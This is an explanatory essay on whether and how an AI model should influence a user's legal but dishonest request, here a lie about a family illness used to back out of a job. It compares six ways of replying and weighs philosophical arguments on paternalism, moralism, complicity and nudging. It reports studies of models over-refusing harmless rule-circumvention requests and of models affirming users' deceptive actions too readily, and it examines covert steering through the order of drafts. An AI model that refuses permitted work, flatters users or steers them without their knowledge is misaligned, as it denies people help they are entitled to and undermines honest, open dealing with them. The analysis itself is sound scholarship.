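# When an AI assistant should try to improve a user's moral conduct

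## Legal but questionable requests and the ways an assistant can respond

A *legal but ethically questionable request* is a request for help with something the law allows but many reasonable people would think wrong, such as breaking a promise, giving a false excuse, or profiting from what another person does not know. An assistant can simply help, or it can try to influence what the user does. Some ways of influencing the user are much more open than others.

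The running example in this section is a user in New Jersey who has accepted a job at a small firm and is due to start on Monday. On Sunday night, the user asks an assistant to write a message to the owner that withdraws the acceptance and blames an illness in the family. The user admits to the assistant that nobody in the family is ill.

The withdrawal is almost certainly lawful. Under *at-will employment*, either side may end the relationship at any time, for any reason or none, and National Law Review's *Can an Employer Legally Withdraw a Job Offer after It's Been Made?* gives this as the default in New Jersey and nearly every other state. The firm could generally have withdrawn its offer that same Sunday too, even after the user had accepted it. CBIA's *HR Hotline* (2020), an advice column from a Connecticut business association, notes an exception for formal contracts that promise employment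 for a set period or limit the grounds for ending it. As for the excuse, the law does not ordinarily punish a lie told to escape an awkward conversation.

The request contains two moral problems, a broken commitment and a lie, and either can occur without the other. *Why New Hires Quit Before They Start and How to Prevent It* (Maurer, 2018), an article for the human resources association SHRM, describes a candidate who returned a signed offer letter, then telephoned the day before his start date to say he had accepted another offer. He broke his commitment but, as far as anyone knows, told the truth about why, and the recruiter was still livid. A new hire who invents an illness to start a week late lies but still honors the commitment to take the job.

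In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, summarised in *Reneging on Job Offer After Accepting*, 28% of workers said they had backed out of a job offer after accepting it. That figure covers every kind of withdrawal, early or late, honest or not, so it doesn't show how often people back out with a lie on a Sunday night. Paul McDonald, an executive at the firm, called cold feet understandable but "ghosting" (vanishing without a word) unacceptable, and advised candidates to be honest with the hiring manager.

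The broken commitment harms the firm first. The owner has an empty desk on Monday and must restart the search, and colleagues pick up the work. Other applicants may have lost out too, if the owner turned them away. Employers of any size can have preparations under way by then. HR Daily Advisor's *When a Candidate Says No, After Saying Yes* reports that the Indianapolis Colts had already scheduled a news conference to introduce the American football coach Josh McDaniels when he pulled out at the last minute after accepting the team's top job. The lie also gives the owner a false belief, so they may send sympathy, offer a later start date or hold the job open for someone who is never coming. The user gets an easier evening, at some risk to their reputation if the story comes out. Nearly all of the harm falls on *third parties*, the people outside the conversation whom the user's plan affects.

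### Six responses

An assistant has at least six ways to answer. The samples below show the part of each reply that sets it apart.

| Response | Sample |
|---|---|
| Help in silence | "I'm so sorry to write this late. A close relative fell seriously ill this weekend, and I have to withdraw from the position." |
| Help and add a relevant fact | "Here's the message. By the way, unless your contract says otherwise, you can withdraw without giving any reason." |
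| Ask a question | "Is there something that makes you want to avoid telling them you've changed your mind?" |
| Nudge | "Here are two versions. The first reads: 'I've decided not to take the position, and I'm sorry to tell you so late.' The second, below it, mentions the family illness." |
| State a concern once, then help | "One concern: the owner may hold the job open for you because of an illness that didn't happen. Here's the message you asked for." |
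| Decline the false part and do the rest | "I'd rather not write the part about the illness, but here is a message that withdraws tonight and apologises for the short notice." |

If an assistant helps with a lie and doesn't comment on it, the question remains whether the lie is the user's or the assistant's. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its AI model Claude should think and behave, applies the model's honesty rules only to its own sincere assertions. Whether Claude should draft a deception for someone else is then a question about harm. So an assistant could follow a strict rule against lying and still write the illness message.

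The added fact in the table contains no moral language, but it removes the most likely motive for the lie, which is the belief that the firm is owed an explanation. Choosing which fact to mention still steers the user. It would have been equally accurate and relevant to say that employers rarely check such stories, but that would have encouraged the lie. Questions can steer too. "Have you thought about how the owner will feel?" has only one comfortable answer, while the question in the table could bring out something the assistant needs to know.

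A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008, with examples such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. In the job example, the user sees both drafts and can copy either. The assistant can influence the choice only through the order of the drafts, which it doesn't explain. In a *challenge*, the assistant openly tells the user its moral concern and the reason for it, and the user can answer or ignore it. Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to comply with a request while voicing disagreement, as in the fifth row.

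An assistant that declines the false part treats the two moral problems differently, withholding the lie but helping with the broken commitment. The six responses do not include outright refusal, which would do little for the firm, since the user could type the excuse unaided in a minute, or send nothing and let the owner find out on Monday morning. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes rules along these lines: when a rule forbids the most helpful response, the model should give whatever help is still permissible, and it should not treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

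### Comment, and whether the user asked for it

*Moral comment* is anything an assistant says that bears on whether the user's plan is right. The term is deliberately broad and covers questions and added facts as well as challenges. A nudge that works only through the order in which the assistant presents two drafts may contain no moral comment.

A comment is *unsolicited* if the user did not ask for it. Many people do ask, as on the Reddit forum AITA ("Am I the asshole?"), where they describe a conflict and invite strangers to judge them. In a variant, WIBTA ("Would I be the asshole?"), they ask about something they have not yet done. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses posts of this kind to study language models and scores their responses with a *model judge*, which is another language model. The judge's instructions list contemplated acts such as sending an email, cancelling a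 trip or invoicing some hours. They also separate the act from the feelings around it. If a user asks whether to send the email, telling them that their disappointment is understandable does not count as clearing them of blame.

The user in the job example has asked only for a draft, so any moral comment would be unsolicited. With other requests, it is harder to tell whether the user wants moral comment. A user who asks "Does this message sound OK?" might be asking about its tone, its plausibility, or whether it is right to send it.

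Critics of unsolicited comment have several distinct complaints. *Moralism* is moral judgment that is excessive, misplaced or made by someone who has no business making it. *Standing* is the entitlement to criticise someone, whether or not the criticism is true; a friend who lied to an employer last month may lack it and still be right. *Preachiness* is moral comment that the user finds needless, repeated, too long or condescending. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes one form, "shallow moralizing", which is abstract talk of virtue that never engages with the user's actual situation. Telling the Sunday-night user that honesty is the foundation of every professional relationship would qualify, but telling them that the owner may hold the job open probably would not.

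### Harm to the user and harm to others

*Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, adds that the interference goes against the person's will. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, which covers any interference with a person's decision-making that is contrary or indifferent to their values or preferences. Under that definition, steering someone could count as paternalism even if it doesn't stop them from doing anything.

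Both definitions depend on whose good the interference is meant to serve. If the assistant speaks up about the illness story to protect the firm, it is not being paternalistic. If it speaks up to make the user more honest, it may be, because a better character is one of the user's own goods. John Stuart Mill also counted moral good as part of a person's own good. He argued that power may be exercised over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that a man's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), a course handout, sets this passage beside Dworkin's definition. However, Mill was writing about compulsion, and advice does not compel the user.

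Developers' rules make roughly the same distinction between risks to the user and harm to others. The rules in *SIGMA* give weight to a user's acceptance of a risk that falls on the user alone. Anthropic tells Claude that it may express concern about a dangerous but legal venture and should then respect the person's decision, but it asks for care with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". Some cases are treated as risks to the user even though other people are involved. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, gives the example of someone who might on reflection regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The concern in that example is the sender's regret rather than the email's effect on the recipient.

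When a third party stands to lose, it is unclear how far an assistant should take the user's side. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out that the idea of an assistant presumably permits some partiality towards the person it assists, so strict impartiality may be the wrong standard. They consider it a failure for an assistant to favour the user disproportionately at society's expense, or to favour society disproportionately at the user's expense, for instance by unduly limiting the user's freedom.

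### Questionable and illegal

The job request is lawful partly because of where the user lives. In England, accepting an unconditional offer ordinarily forms a contract, and a new hire who then withdraws without notice may breach it. Small changes to the facts can matter just as much. If the user had received a signing bonus and wanted the illness story to keep it, the message might be part of a fraud.

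Law and morality also differ when breaking a rule is not wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on synthetic requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of their responses, even when the request posed no wider danger and the model discussed why the rule had lost its force. Because the requests were synthetic, the figure doesn't show how often real users meet such refusals. It suggests, though, that models can treat the existence of a rule as settling the moral question. An assistant with that habit might make the opposite error with the Sunday night message, and see nothing to think about because no rule forbids it.

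### Four features that vary between cases

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be. A five-person firm that has turned down another candidate who was ready to sign loses more than a chain with a waiting list of applicants, and a false excuse for missing a dinner does less harm than either. Severity also depends on how many people are affected.

*Reversibility* is how far anyone can undo the harm. The firm can hire again, though that costs money. The lie is harder to take back once the owner has replied with condolences. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh both features and the probability of harm, and the rules in *SIGMA* include all three.

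Moral questions also differ in how contested they are, even within the job example. Few people would defend inventing a sick relative for convenience, but many would defend leaving an at-will job before it starts, because the firm kept the same freedom for itself. Further along the range, some people think a request for a beef recipe involves a serious wrong, while most consider it ordinary. Under the *SIGMA* rules, a model should not limit its help merely because a request is uncomfortable, controversial or unfamiliar.

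Another factor is *how much the assistant knows*. It hears one side of the story and, as Anthropic acknowledges, usually cannot check it. In the job example, the user has said that the illness is invented but not why they want to withdraw. They may have received a better offer. Or the owner may have made a sexual remark at the last meeting, and the sick relative is the safest excuse the user can think of. Many people who would object to the lie in the first case would help write it in the second.

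### One reply, many users

A friend who hears about the Sunday-night plan answers one person, but an assistant gets the same request from many people and will tend to respond to all of them in the way its developer trained it to by default. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to treat its answer as closer to a policy than to an individual choice. People already commonly use these systems for personal advice. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance. Current models also lean towards approval by default. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users'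 actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the user described deception or something illegal. Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, and *social sycophancy* as the form that concerns a user's actions, perspective or self-image. Their comparison measures how far models differ from people, but it cannot by itself show that people affirm each other's actions the right amount.

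An assistant also has no obvious human role to copy. The same user may treat it as a personal assistant at one moment and as an adviser, confidant or coach the next. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Code That Binds Us* that this makes it harder to decide which norms should govern the relationship. A secretary who took down the illness message without comment would be doing what most employers expect, but a close friend who did the same might seem not to care.

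## Arguments for and against correcting another adult's conduct

Most philosophical arguments about when one adult may correct another assume that both are human. Some apply unchanged when an AI assistant corrects the user who wants to blame a family illness for not turning up on Monday. Others depend on premises that are doubtful when an AI assistant does the correcting.

### Other people's claims

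One argument for speaking starts with the owner of the firm.

1. The owner has a claim to an honest message.
2. The user's plan ignores that claim.
3. Anyone who helps with a plan should take account of the people it affects.
4. So the assistant should raise the owner's claim with the user.

Some writing on AI supports the idea that helpers should consider everyone affected. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) criticise an earlier formal definition of assistance, in which a person and a robot work towards a goal the person has set. That definition does not require the means to be ethical. In their own account, an AI system that assists people must also uphold their fundamental rights. A small employer's interest in hearing the truth about a withdrawal is probably not a fundamental right, though, so the job example needs the weaker premise in the list.

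The argument doesn't show that taking account of the owner requires talking to the user about it. The user already knows that the illness is false, so a reminder that lying is wrong would tell them nothing. But they may not have realised that the owner could hold the job open. Speaking up does the most good when the user has overlooked an effect on someone else. If they have seen the effect and don't care, a comment will probably achieve little, and the assistant has to decide whether to help at all.

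### Sharing in the lie

Philosophers call it *complicity* to contribute knowingly to another person's wrong. If complicity is wrong, and drafting a lie for someone contributes to that lie, then whoever drafts a message falsely claiming illness shares responsibility for the deception.

In the sample reply for silent help, the assistant invented part of the lie. The user mentioned an illness in the family, and the assistant wrote that a close relative "fell seriously ill this weekend", making up the closeness, the seriousness and the date. The defence that the lie belongs to the user and the assistant only typed it therefore doesn't fit this case. If the user could have written the excuse unaided, the assistant's contribution is less important, but the assistant still contributed. Similarly, a friend who telephones the owner pretending to be a worried cousin is involved even if three other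 friends would have made the call.

Avoiding complicity is a better reason for an assistant to decline a request than to comment on it. If a user asks for help with a lie, an assistant that states a concern and then writes the lie has still written it, and can no longer say it missed the problem.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says it is a person's own business to avoid deserving remorse, but others have a related duty not to give him "occasion of stumbling", that is, not to tempt him into conduct for which his conscience may later torment him. A polished, ready-to-send excuse could be such an occasion. However, Kant sets no definite limits to this duty. It also protects the user's conscience rather than the owner, and it calls for restraint in helping rather than moral comment.

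It is unclear whether an AI system can be complicit in anything. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots are not the kind of moral agents that can apologise, since a serious apology involves taking responsibility. If so, an assistant may be equally unable to share the blame for a lie in a message it writes. But the developer still decides whether its product writes such messages, and the argument about complicity applies equally to the developer.

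### Criticism as respect, and Mill on persuasion

Criticism can be a form of respect. Telling a user that another person deserves the truth treats the user as someone who can understand a reason and act on it, rather than as a problem to manage, which is closer to how an assistant treats them if it keeps quiet because it assumes they would never listen. On this view, an assistant that respects the user will say what it thinks.

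This shows that criticism can be respectful, but not that respect requires it. An assistant can also show respect by staying silent because it assumes that the user has already thought about the owner. And criticism can be disrespectful. *Moralism and morally accountable beings* (2005) traces the most extreme moralism to an inability to see the people one judges as real, morally accountable human beings. An assistant comes close to that when it sends a stock paragraph about honesty, but not when it gives the reason for its challenge and leaves room for an answer.

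Mill rejected compelling people for their own good but supported trying to persuade them. In *On Liberty* (1859), he calls a man's own good a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him". Others may press advice on him uninvited, so long as he remains the final judge. Since a comment compels nobody, the user's liberty is no objection to it. Mill is much harsher about conduct that harms other people. He says falsehood in dealing with others is properly subject to moral condemnation, and he no longer treats conduct as private once it breaks a definite obligation to a particular person. The user arguably has such an obligation to the firm.

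Radzik (2012), in *On the Virtue of Minding Our Own Business*, thinks Mill was too relaxed about persuasion. She quotes the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman's warning that persuasion can easily become intimidation and harassment, especially when many people share the criticism. People can experience well-meant reasoning as hostile, and they need some privacy to develop as individuals, which Mill himself cared about. A comment in a private chat is less threatening because no neighbours are listening and the user can close the window. The threat would return if the assistant kept repeating itself or withheld the whole draft until the user agreed.

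### Whether anyone can improve someone else

Kant's best-known argument on this subject runs as follows.

1. A person's moral perfection consists in being able to set their own ends by their own idea of duty.
2. Nobody else can do that for them.
3. Nobody can have a duty to do what only someone else can do.
4. So nobody has a duty to make another person morally perfect.

Kant also says that other people can force a person to act but cannot force that person to adopt an end. His argument is therefore about the user's motives, and it leaves room for others to influence what the user does. If the user sends the honest draft merely because it came first, the owner gets the truth, but the user is no more virtuous than before. Kant's argument is thus an objection to a developer that wants its assistant to make people better, but not to one that only wants to keep employers from being misled.

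Kant recognises a duty to promote other people's happiness, but only by adopting their morally permitted ends. He adds that he may decline to provide things that others consider part of their happiness if he disagrees, unless they have a right to demand them. On this view, an assistant can owe the user help with withdrawing from the job but not with the lie.

### Autonomy when someone else bears the cost

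The argument from *autonomy*, a person's authority over their own life, is that competent adults are entitled to run their own affairs. How the user leaves a job is the user's affair, so on this argument the assistant should do as they ask and keep its opinions to itself.

The argument is weaker here because the usual reasons for deferring to people depend on their bearing the consequences. Mill gives two such reasons, that a person cares most about their own well-being and that they know their own circumstances far better than any outsider does. Neither applies to the owner's interests, because the user has no special concern for the firm and may know little about its staffing. The user also has a motive to underestimate the damage. And unlike someone who risks their own money, the owner has not agreed to the risk.

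The owner has autonomy too. In London and Heidari's formal model, a person's freedom is the set of everything they could manage to be and do, given the resources available to them, the ways they can use those resources, their personal characteristics and the conditions of their society. Information counts as a resource, so telling the user that they can withdraw without giving a reason adds to their resources and may increase their freedom, and it takes nothing away. The lie has the opposite effect on the owner, who must decide whether to hold the job open or phone the next candidate without knowing the most important fact.

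The user still has a good deal of autonomy. They decide whether to leave and what to send, and they may keep their real reason private, since withholding a reason is different from inventing one. They don't have to justify a lawful withdrawal to the assistant before getting help with it. Autonomy also counts against hidden steering, which bypasses the user's judgment, and against making the same point twice.

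### Moralism and minding one's own business

The philosopher Julia Driver defines moralism as the illicit use of moral considerations. Vaccarezza and Zuolo (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, describe the three forms she identifies. *Perfectionism* treats *supererogatory* acts, which are good but beyond the call of duty, as obligatory. *Absolutism* allows no exceptions. The third form presents non-moral matters as moral ones. If unsolicited comments on a user's conduct usually take one of these forms, assistants should avoid them.

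In the job example, an assistant would be perfectionist if it told the user to work for a month out of loyalty. It would be absolutist if it condemned the lie even when the user was escaping a harasser. It would commit the third error if it treated a curt tone as a character flaw. It would make none of these errors by remarking that the owner may hold the job open for no reason. The charge of moralism is a good objection to bad comments, but an assistant can avoid moralism without staying silent. Vaccarezza and Zuolo also identify an opposite failure for each kind of moralism, in which a person takes morality too lightly.

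They add that a judgment can be moralistic because of the relationship between the two people as well as because of its content. One of their examples is a stranger who learns some facts about your life and emails you about your failings as a spouse. Most people would resent the email even if the stranger was right.

Radzik treats minding one's own business as an Aristotelian virtue, which lies between two vices. Someone who has it generally refrains from judging others and intervenes only at the right time, in the right way and to the right degree. People who intervene too much are moralistic or self-righteous, and those who intervene too little are complacent or cowardly. Her reasons for restraint include the difficulty of judging others fairly, respect for reasonable differences, compassion for human weakness, and the temptation to enjoy feeling superior. That temptation presumably matters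 less for an assistant, but the difficulty of judging fairly matters more because the assistant knows only what the user has typed.

Radzik's norm also covers prying. She uses the example of servants in a manor house, who have no power over their employers but can still choose not to listen at keyholes. An assistant could therefore violate the norm just by asking a question such as "Why are you really leaving?", since the answer may be none of its business. In the job example, the assistant asks only whether something makes honesty difficult, and the user can answer yes or no.

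However, the assistant is involved, because the user volunteered the lie and asked for help. Even if the user's private life is not the assistant's concern, the assistant or its developer has a legitimate interest in what the assistant writes.

### Whether an AI needs standing

An assistant that avoids moralism might still lack the standing to correct a user. In *On Minding Your Own Business*, Radzik (2011) objects to the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of accountability because it implies that everyone may sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed. She defends principles for determining who has the standing to sanction.

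Hypocrisy is the most familiar way to lose the standing to criticise others. R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites treat people as morally unequal, because they condemn others while shielding themselves from the same condemnation. Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, finds serious objections to the usual accounts of what is wrong with hypocrisy, including the view that it disregards people's moral equality. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* argues that some recent discussions of how hypocrisy affects standing mischaracterise hypocrisy itself.

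An AI assistant may object to one user's lie an hour after writing a similar lie for another. If this is hypocrisy at all, it is an unusual kind, because the assistant has no reputation of its own to protect. The more serious argument is that the assistant is outside the practice of blame altogether.

1. To blame someone, one must be answerable to the same moral standards.
2. An AI system lives no moral life and bears no blame.
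3. So an AI system has no standing to blame the user.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people in conversation keep score of each other's commitments. People assess an AI system's output as part of that practice, but the system keeps no score itself. The paper also treats standing as something human practices confer rather than a capacity, so a more capable model would not gain standing simply by reasoning better. Some philosophers think it can make sense to blame AI systems, which would weaken the second premise.

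If that conclusion is right, an assistant has no business telling the user that they ought to be ashamed, but it can still do most of what the job example calls for. It doesn't need standing to tell the user that they can withdraw without giving a reason, or to ask a genuine question, although "How could you do that to them?" is blame phrased as a question. It can also express concern without blame by describing what may happen to the owner. Nor does it need standing to judge the user in order to decline to write the illness excuse, because it is setting limits on its own work.

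A lack of standing doesn't make every moral comment acceptable. Vaccarezza and Zuolo observe that only a person can be a blamer, but judgments and theories can be moralistic. An assistant's reply could therefore be moralistic even if there is no blamer.

### Disagreement and missing facts

An assistant should not correct a user without good reason to think they are wrong. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and the assistant rarely has all the facts, so saying nothing might seem best.

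The argument is strong when a user asks for a beef recipe and weak when a user invents an illness for convenience. Mill knew that moral certainty often depends on where someone grew up. He wrote that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A language model's moral views similarly depend on its training. But Mill thought that fallible people could still act on their beliefs, and that the remedy for fallibility was to keep opinions open to contradiction. An assistant can follow him by giving a reason the user can dispute.

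It is harder to know how far to trust the assistant's judgment. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) found that models could comfortably defend their moral reasoning against critical questions. The same models had failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent when they acted as agents. A model may therefore argue well for a verdict it does not hold consistently, and a fluent defence is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

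When an assistant lacks facts, it has more reason to ask about them than to stay silent. If the owner made a sexual remark at the last meeting, objecting to the false excuse would be badly misplaced. But an assistant that writes it without comment also relies on only the user's side of the story, because the owner isn't there to respond.

### One adviser, many people

If a friend gives bad moral advice, other friends may correct it, but a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in every conversation. So it seems an assistant should hold back in cases where a friend might speak. Mill included "the moral coercion of public opinion" among the forms of compulsion he wanted to limit. One remark from an assistant isn't coercion, but the same remark made to millions of people could start to resemble it.

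Silence also has effects at scale. Suppose 1,000 people send the Sunday-night request, of whom 950 want an easy exit and 50 are afraid of the owner (these numbers are invented). If the assistant helps without comment, it writes 950 lies of convenience. If it declines to claim an illness, the 50 frightened people don't get the draft they wanted. Asking a question first adds one message for each user, and it can separate the two groups if people answer honestly.

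Repeated error is most dangerous with contested verdicts and least dangerous with facts that anyone can check. The danger also applies to approval, which current models already give more freely than people do. Gabriel and colleagues warn that assistants could influence who people want to become, and that evaluations of the model alone tend to miss effects on society. An assistant's replies could therefore each look harmless but together shift what people consider normal.

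### Taking a moral verdict on trust

*Moral testimony* is a moral claim that someone accepts because another person said so. In a common example, Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they don't have the same worry about relying on a friend for train times. The worry also applies to proposals for machines that give moral advice.

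Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists several possible explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Relying on testimony may damage a person's character. Or people may have reason to seek *moral understanding* instead, which in Hills's account consists of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. The pessimist's argument based on understanding is:

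1. A good person needs to understand why acts are right or wrong.
2. Testimony provides knowledge at best, without understanding.
3. So people should not settle moral questions by taking someone's word.

According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't merely have access to one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a Kantian version of this view, in which someone who acts simply because they were told to is not acting from duty.

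A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that understanding matters and that testimony cannot supply it. It replies that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would not obviously leave anyone with more understanding. This seems right, especially when other people stand to lose. If the user tells the owner the truth only because the assistant said they should, the owner still gets the truth. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes an earlier step in the argument, holding that moral understanding simply is the ability to know right from wrong. It also faults Hills for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. If that experience matters, its absence is a problem for an AI adviser, which has never let an employer down.

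The blog post's reply depends on the testimony being reliable, which models' inconsistent verdicts make doubtful. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by giving reasons. If it says only "That would be wrong", the user has to decide whether to trust it, whereas if it points out that the owner may hold the job open, the user can judge whether that matters.

### What each argument permits in the job example

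The table uses the six sample replies as worded earlier and applies to a user who wants to back out for convenience. Four of the replies include the false excuse: silent help, the added fact, the nudge, and the concern followed by help.

| Argument | Permits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's claims | Fact, question, nudge, concern, declining the false part | Silent help |
| Complicity | Question, declining the false part | The four replies that include the lie |
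| Criticism as respect | Fact, question, concern, declining the false part | Nudge; silence that assumes the user won't listen |
| Mill on persuasion | All six, since none compels the user | None |
| Kant on another's perfection | All six, if the aim is not to perfect the user | None |
| Autonomy | All except the nudge, with any concern stated once | Nudge |
| Moralism | All six as worded | None |
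| Minding one's own business | Silent help, fact, declining the false part; question or concern if it serves a worthy purpose | Nudge, if it serves no such purpose |
| Lack of standing | All six, if the concern describes effects and doesn't blame | None |
| Disagreement and missing facts | Fact, question, a tentative concern | Declining before asking |
| Scale | Fact, question, concern on a point few dispute | Silent help, nudge |
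| Pessimism about testimony | All except the nudge, if any moral comment comes with a reason | Nudge |

Asking the question is the only reply that every argument permits, though it leaves the user without a message until they answer. Adding the fact is nearly as good, and the complicity argument counts against it only because the sample includes the lie. An assistant could give the same fact with an honest draft. The arguments don't settle whether it should also write that the user is ill if the user still wants it to. The complicity argument counts against doing so, and autonomy is a weak reply when the lie harms the owner. The user also loses little by having to write one sentence themselves. If the user answers that they are afraid of the owner, the lie may not be wrong at all, and an assistant that helped write it would then not be complicit in a wrong.

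## Nudges, questions and reasons as means of moral influence

Suppose the Sunday-night user is not afraid of the owner and simply wants an easy way out, and that the owner's interest in the truth justifies some attempt to influence the user. The assistant could give a reason, ask a question, or arrange its reply so that the honest message is the easiest one to send. All three might lead the user to send the same message, but they treat the user differently. Most of the philosophical work on this choice is about governments and employers, and it centres on the nudge.

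### Nudging and manipulation

Thaler and Sunstein call the context in which people make a decision its *choice architecture*. A nudge works through some aspect of that context, leaving options open and incentives largely unchanged. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", a condition from their book that Nagatsu (2015) quotes in *Social Nudges*. In a standard example, an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, which leads more people to save without requiring anyone to.

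The reply with two drafts meets this condition, but withholding all help until the user promised to be honest would not.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites a definition by Susser and colleagues, on which online manipulation uses deception or trickery to change a person's decisions, by altering either their options or how they perceive them. A nudge that deceives nobody is not manipulation by this definition. But if an assistant falsely tells a user who plans to lie to an employer that employers always check such stories, that is manipulation, even if it leads the user to send an honest message.

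### Whether steering is unavoidable

One defence of nudging is that nobody can avoid it:

1. People always choose in some context, with the options in some order and some result if they do nothing.
2. That context affects what they choose.
3. So some influence of this kind is inevitable, and it is pointless to object to it in general.

Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, argues that nudges leave human agency intact, since people remain free to choose and always choose within some choice architecture. An assistant that offers two drafts, for example, has to put one of them first.

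Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that the second step is often false. *Framing effects*, in which equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to different decisions, are hard to establish, and some shrink with experience. For many choices, then, several equivalent presentations would produce about the same result. Koralus also denies that an unavoidable context has to be designed, since many old cities have street layouts that developed without a planner. The employer in the pension example could instead make everyone choose yes or no, which delays people but need not favour either answer.

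The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They add that deliberate shaping still imposes one agent's will on another, even if chance would have distorted the choice just as much (quoted in Collins, 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* similarly argues that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intervene deliberately.

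The defence does little to justify what the assistant did in the job example anyway. The user asked for one message, but the assistant chose to write two and chose their order, when it could have asked which kind the user wanted. A model might also put honest drafts first out of a habit that its developer didn't intend. But if the developer notices the habit and decides to keep it, it becomes a design choice.

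### Nudging for someone else's benefit

Thaler and Sunstein call their programme *libertarian paternalism*, and its usual justification is that nudges make people better off by their own standards. Guala and Mittone, in *A Political Justification of Nudging*, point out that this tacitly assumes people mostly bear the consequences of their own bad decisions. In the job example, the lie would mostly harm the owner. A nudge for the owner's sake is not paternalistic, so the assistant has to justify it by the harm the lie would do, rather than by predicting that the user will be grateful. The assistant may also want to spare the user the embarrassment of being caught, which would be a paternalistic reason for the same nudge.

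DesRoches, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *When is green nudging ethically permissible?*, argue that nudges which protect third parties are easier to justify, other things being equal. They focus on environmental harm, with examples such as automatic enrolment in a green energy tariff. They consider such a nudge permissible if it works, is cost-effective, and does enough good to outweigh its downsides, including any loss of autonomy for the people nudged.

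Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, finds nudges for social benefit more worrying than most because they may move people away from what they already want overall. He thinks a nudge is less troubling when it corrects ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or queasiness, because it then moves people towards what they want overall.

These positions are compatible. Harm to the owner gives the assistant a stronger reason to influence the user, but the user has less reason to welcome that influence and so more reason to want it to be open. The user's reason for lying also matters. Someone who values honesty but dreads an awkward conversation is queasy, in Bovens's terms, and the honest draft suits their own values. If the user thinks employers don't deserve honesty, the same draft steers them against their own view. The assistant usually can't tell which kind of user it is helping.

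Nagatsu defends nudges for social benefit by pointing to *social dilemmas*. In these situations, each person does best by cheating while others cooperate, but everyone prefers general cooperation to general cheating. A nudge towards cooperation can therefore serve the preferences of the person nudged. The user presumably wants employers to be truthful too. However, this defence works only if enough other people cooperate, and a user who sends an honest message on Sunday may still encounter a dishonest employer next year.

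### Three objections to nudging

Hausman and Welch object that nudges can bypass a person's judgment. They distinguish freedom, which depends on the options a person has, from autonomy, which is a person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge can reduce autonomy without reducing freedom because it influences people by means other than rational persuasion. To the extent that nudges are meant to undermine this control, Hausman and Welch consider them "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes. This could threaten liberty more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt, since the driver at least knows about the fine and decides to comply.

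By this reasoning, openly declining to write the illness excuse may be less objectionable than a hidden push towards honesty, although it gives the user less help. The user knows what the assistant has refused to do and can still write it themselves. Hausman and Welch are also less troubled by measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favouring either option. An assistant could similarly suggest that the user reread the message before sending it.

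They admit that rational persuasion is rarely pure, because a listener may respond to a smile or an air of authority instead of the argument. A user may respond to an assistant's fluent prose in the same way. But they see a large difference between trying to persuade someone with facts and valid arguments and trying to exploit their inattention.

Bovens's objections concern transparency and character. He points out that many nudges "work best in the dark", and he distinguishes two kinds of transparency. With *type transparency*, people know that an institution uses a certain technique. With *token transparency*, they can recognise each use of it. A developer that published a general statement about encouraging honesty through the order of drafts would provide only type transparency. Bovens requires that a watchful person could in principle recognise every nudge, which rules out subliminal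 images.

Just as a cafeteria customer can see that the fruit comes before the cake, the user in the job example can see which draft comes first, but the user may not realize that the order has a purpose. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* calls a nudge non-transparent if the people affected cannot reconstruct who is behind it, what the intention is, or how it works. Many users would fail to reconstruct the intention behind the order of two drafts.

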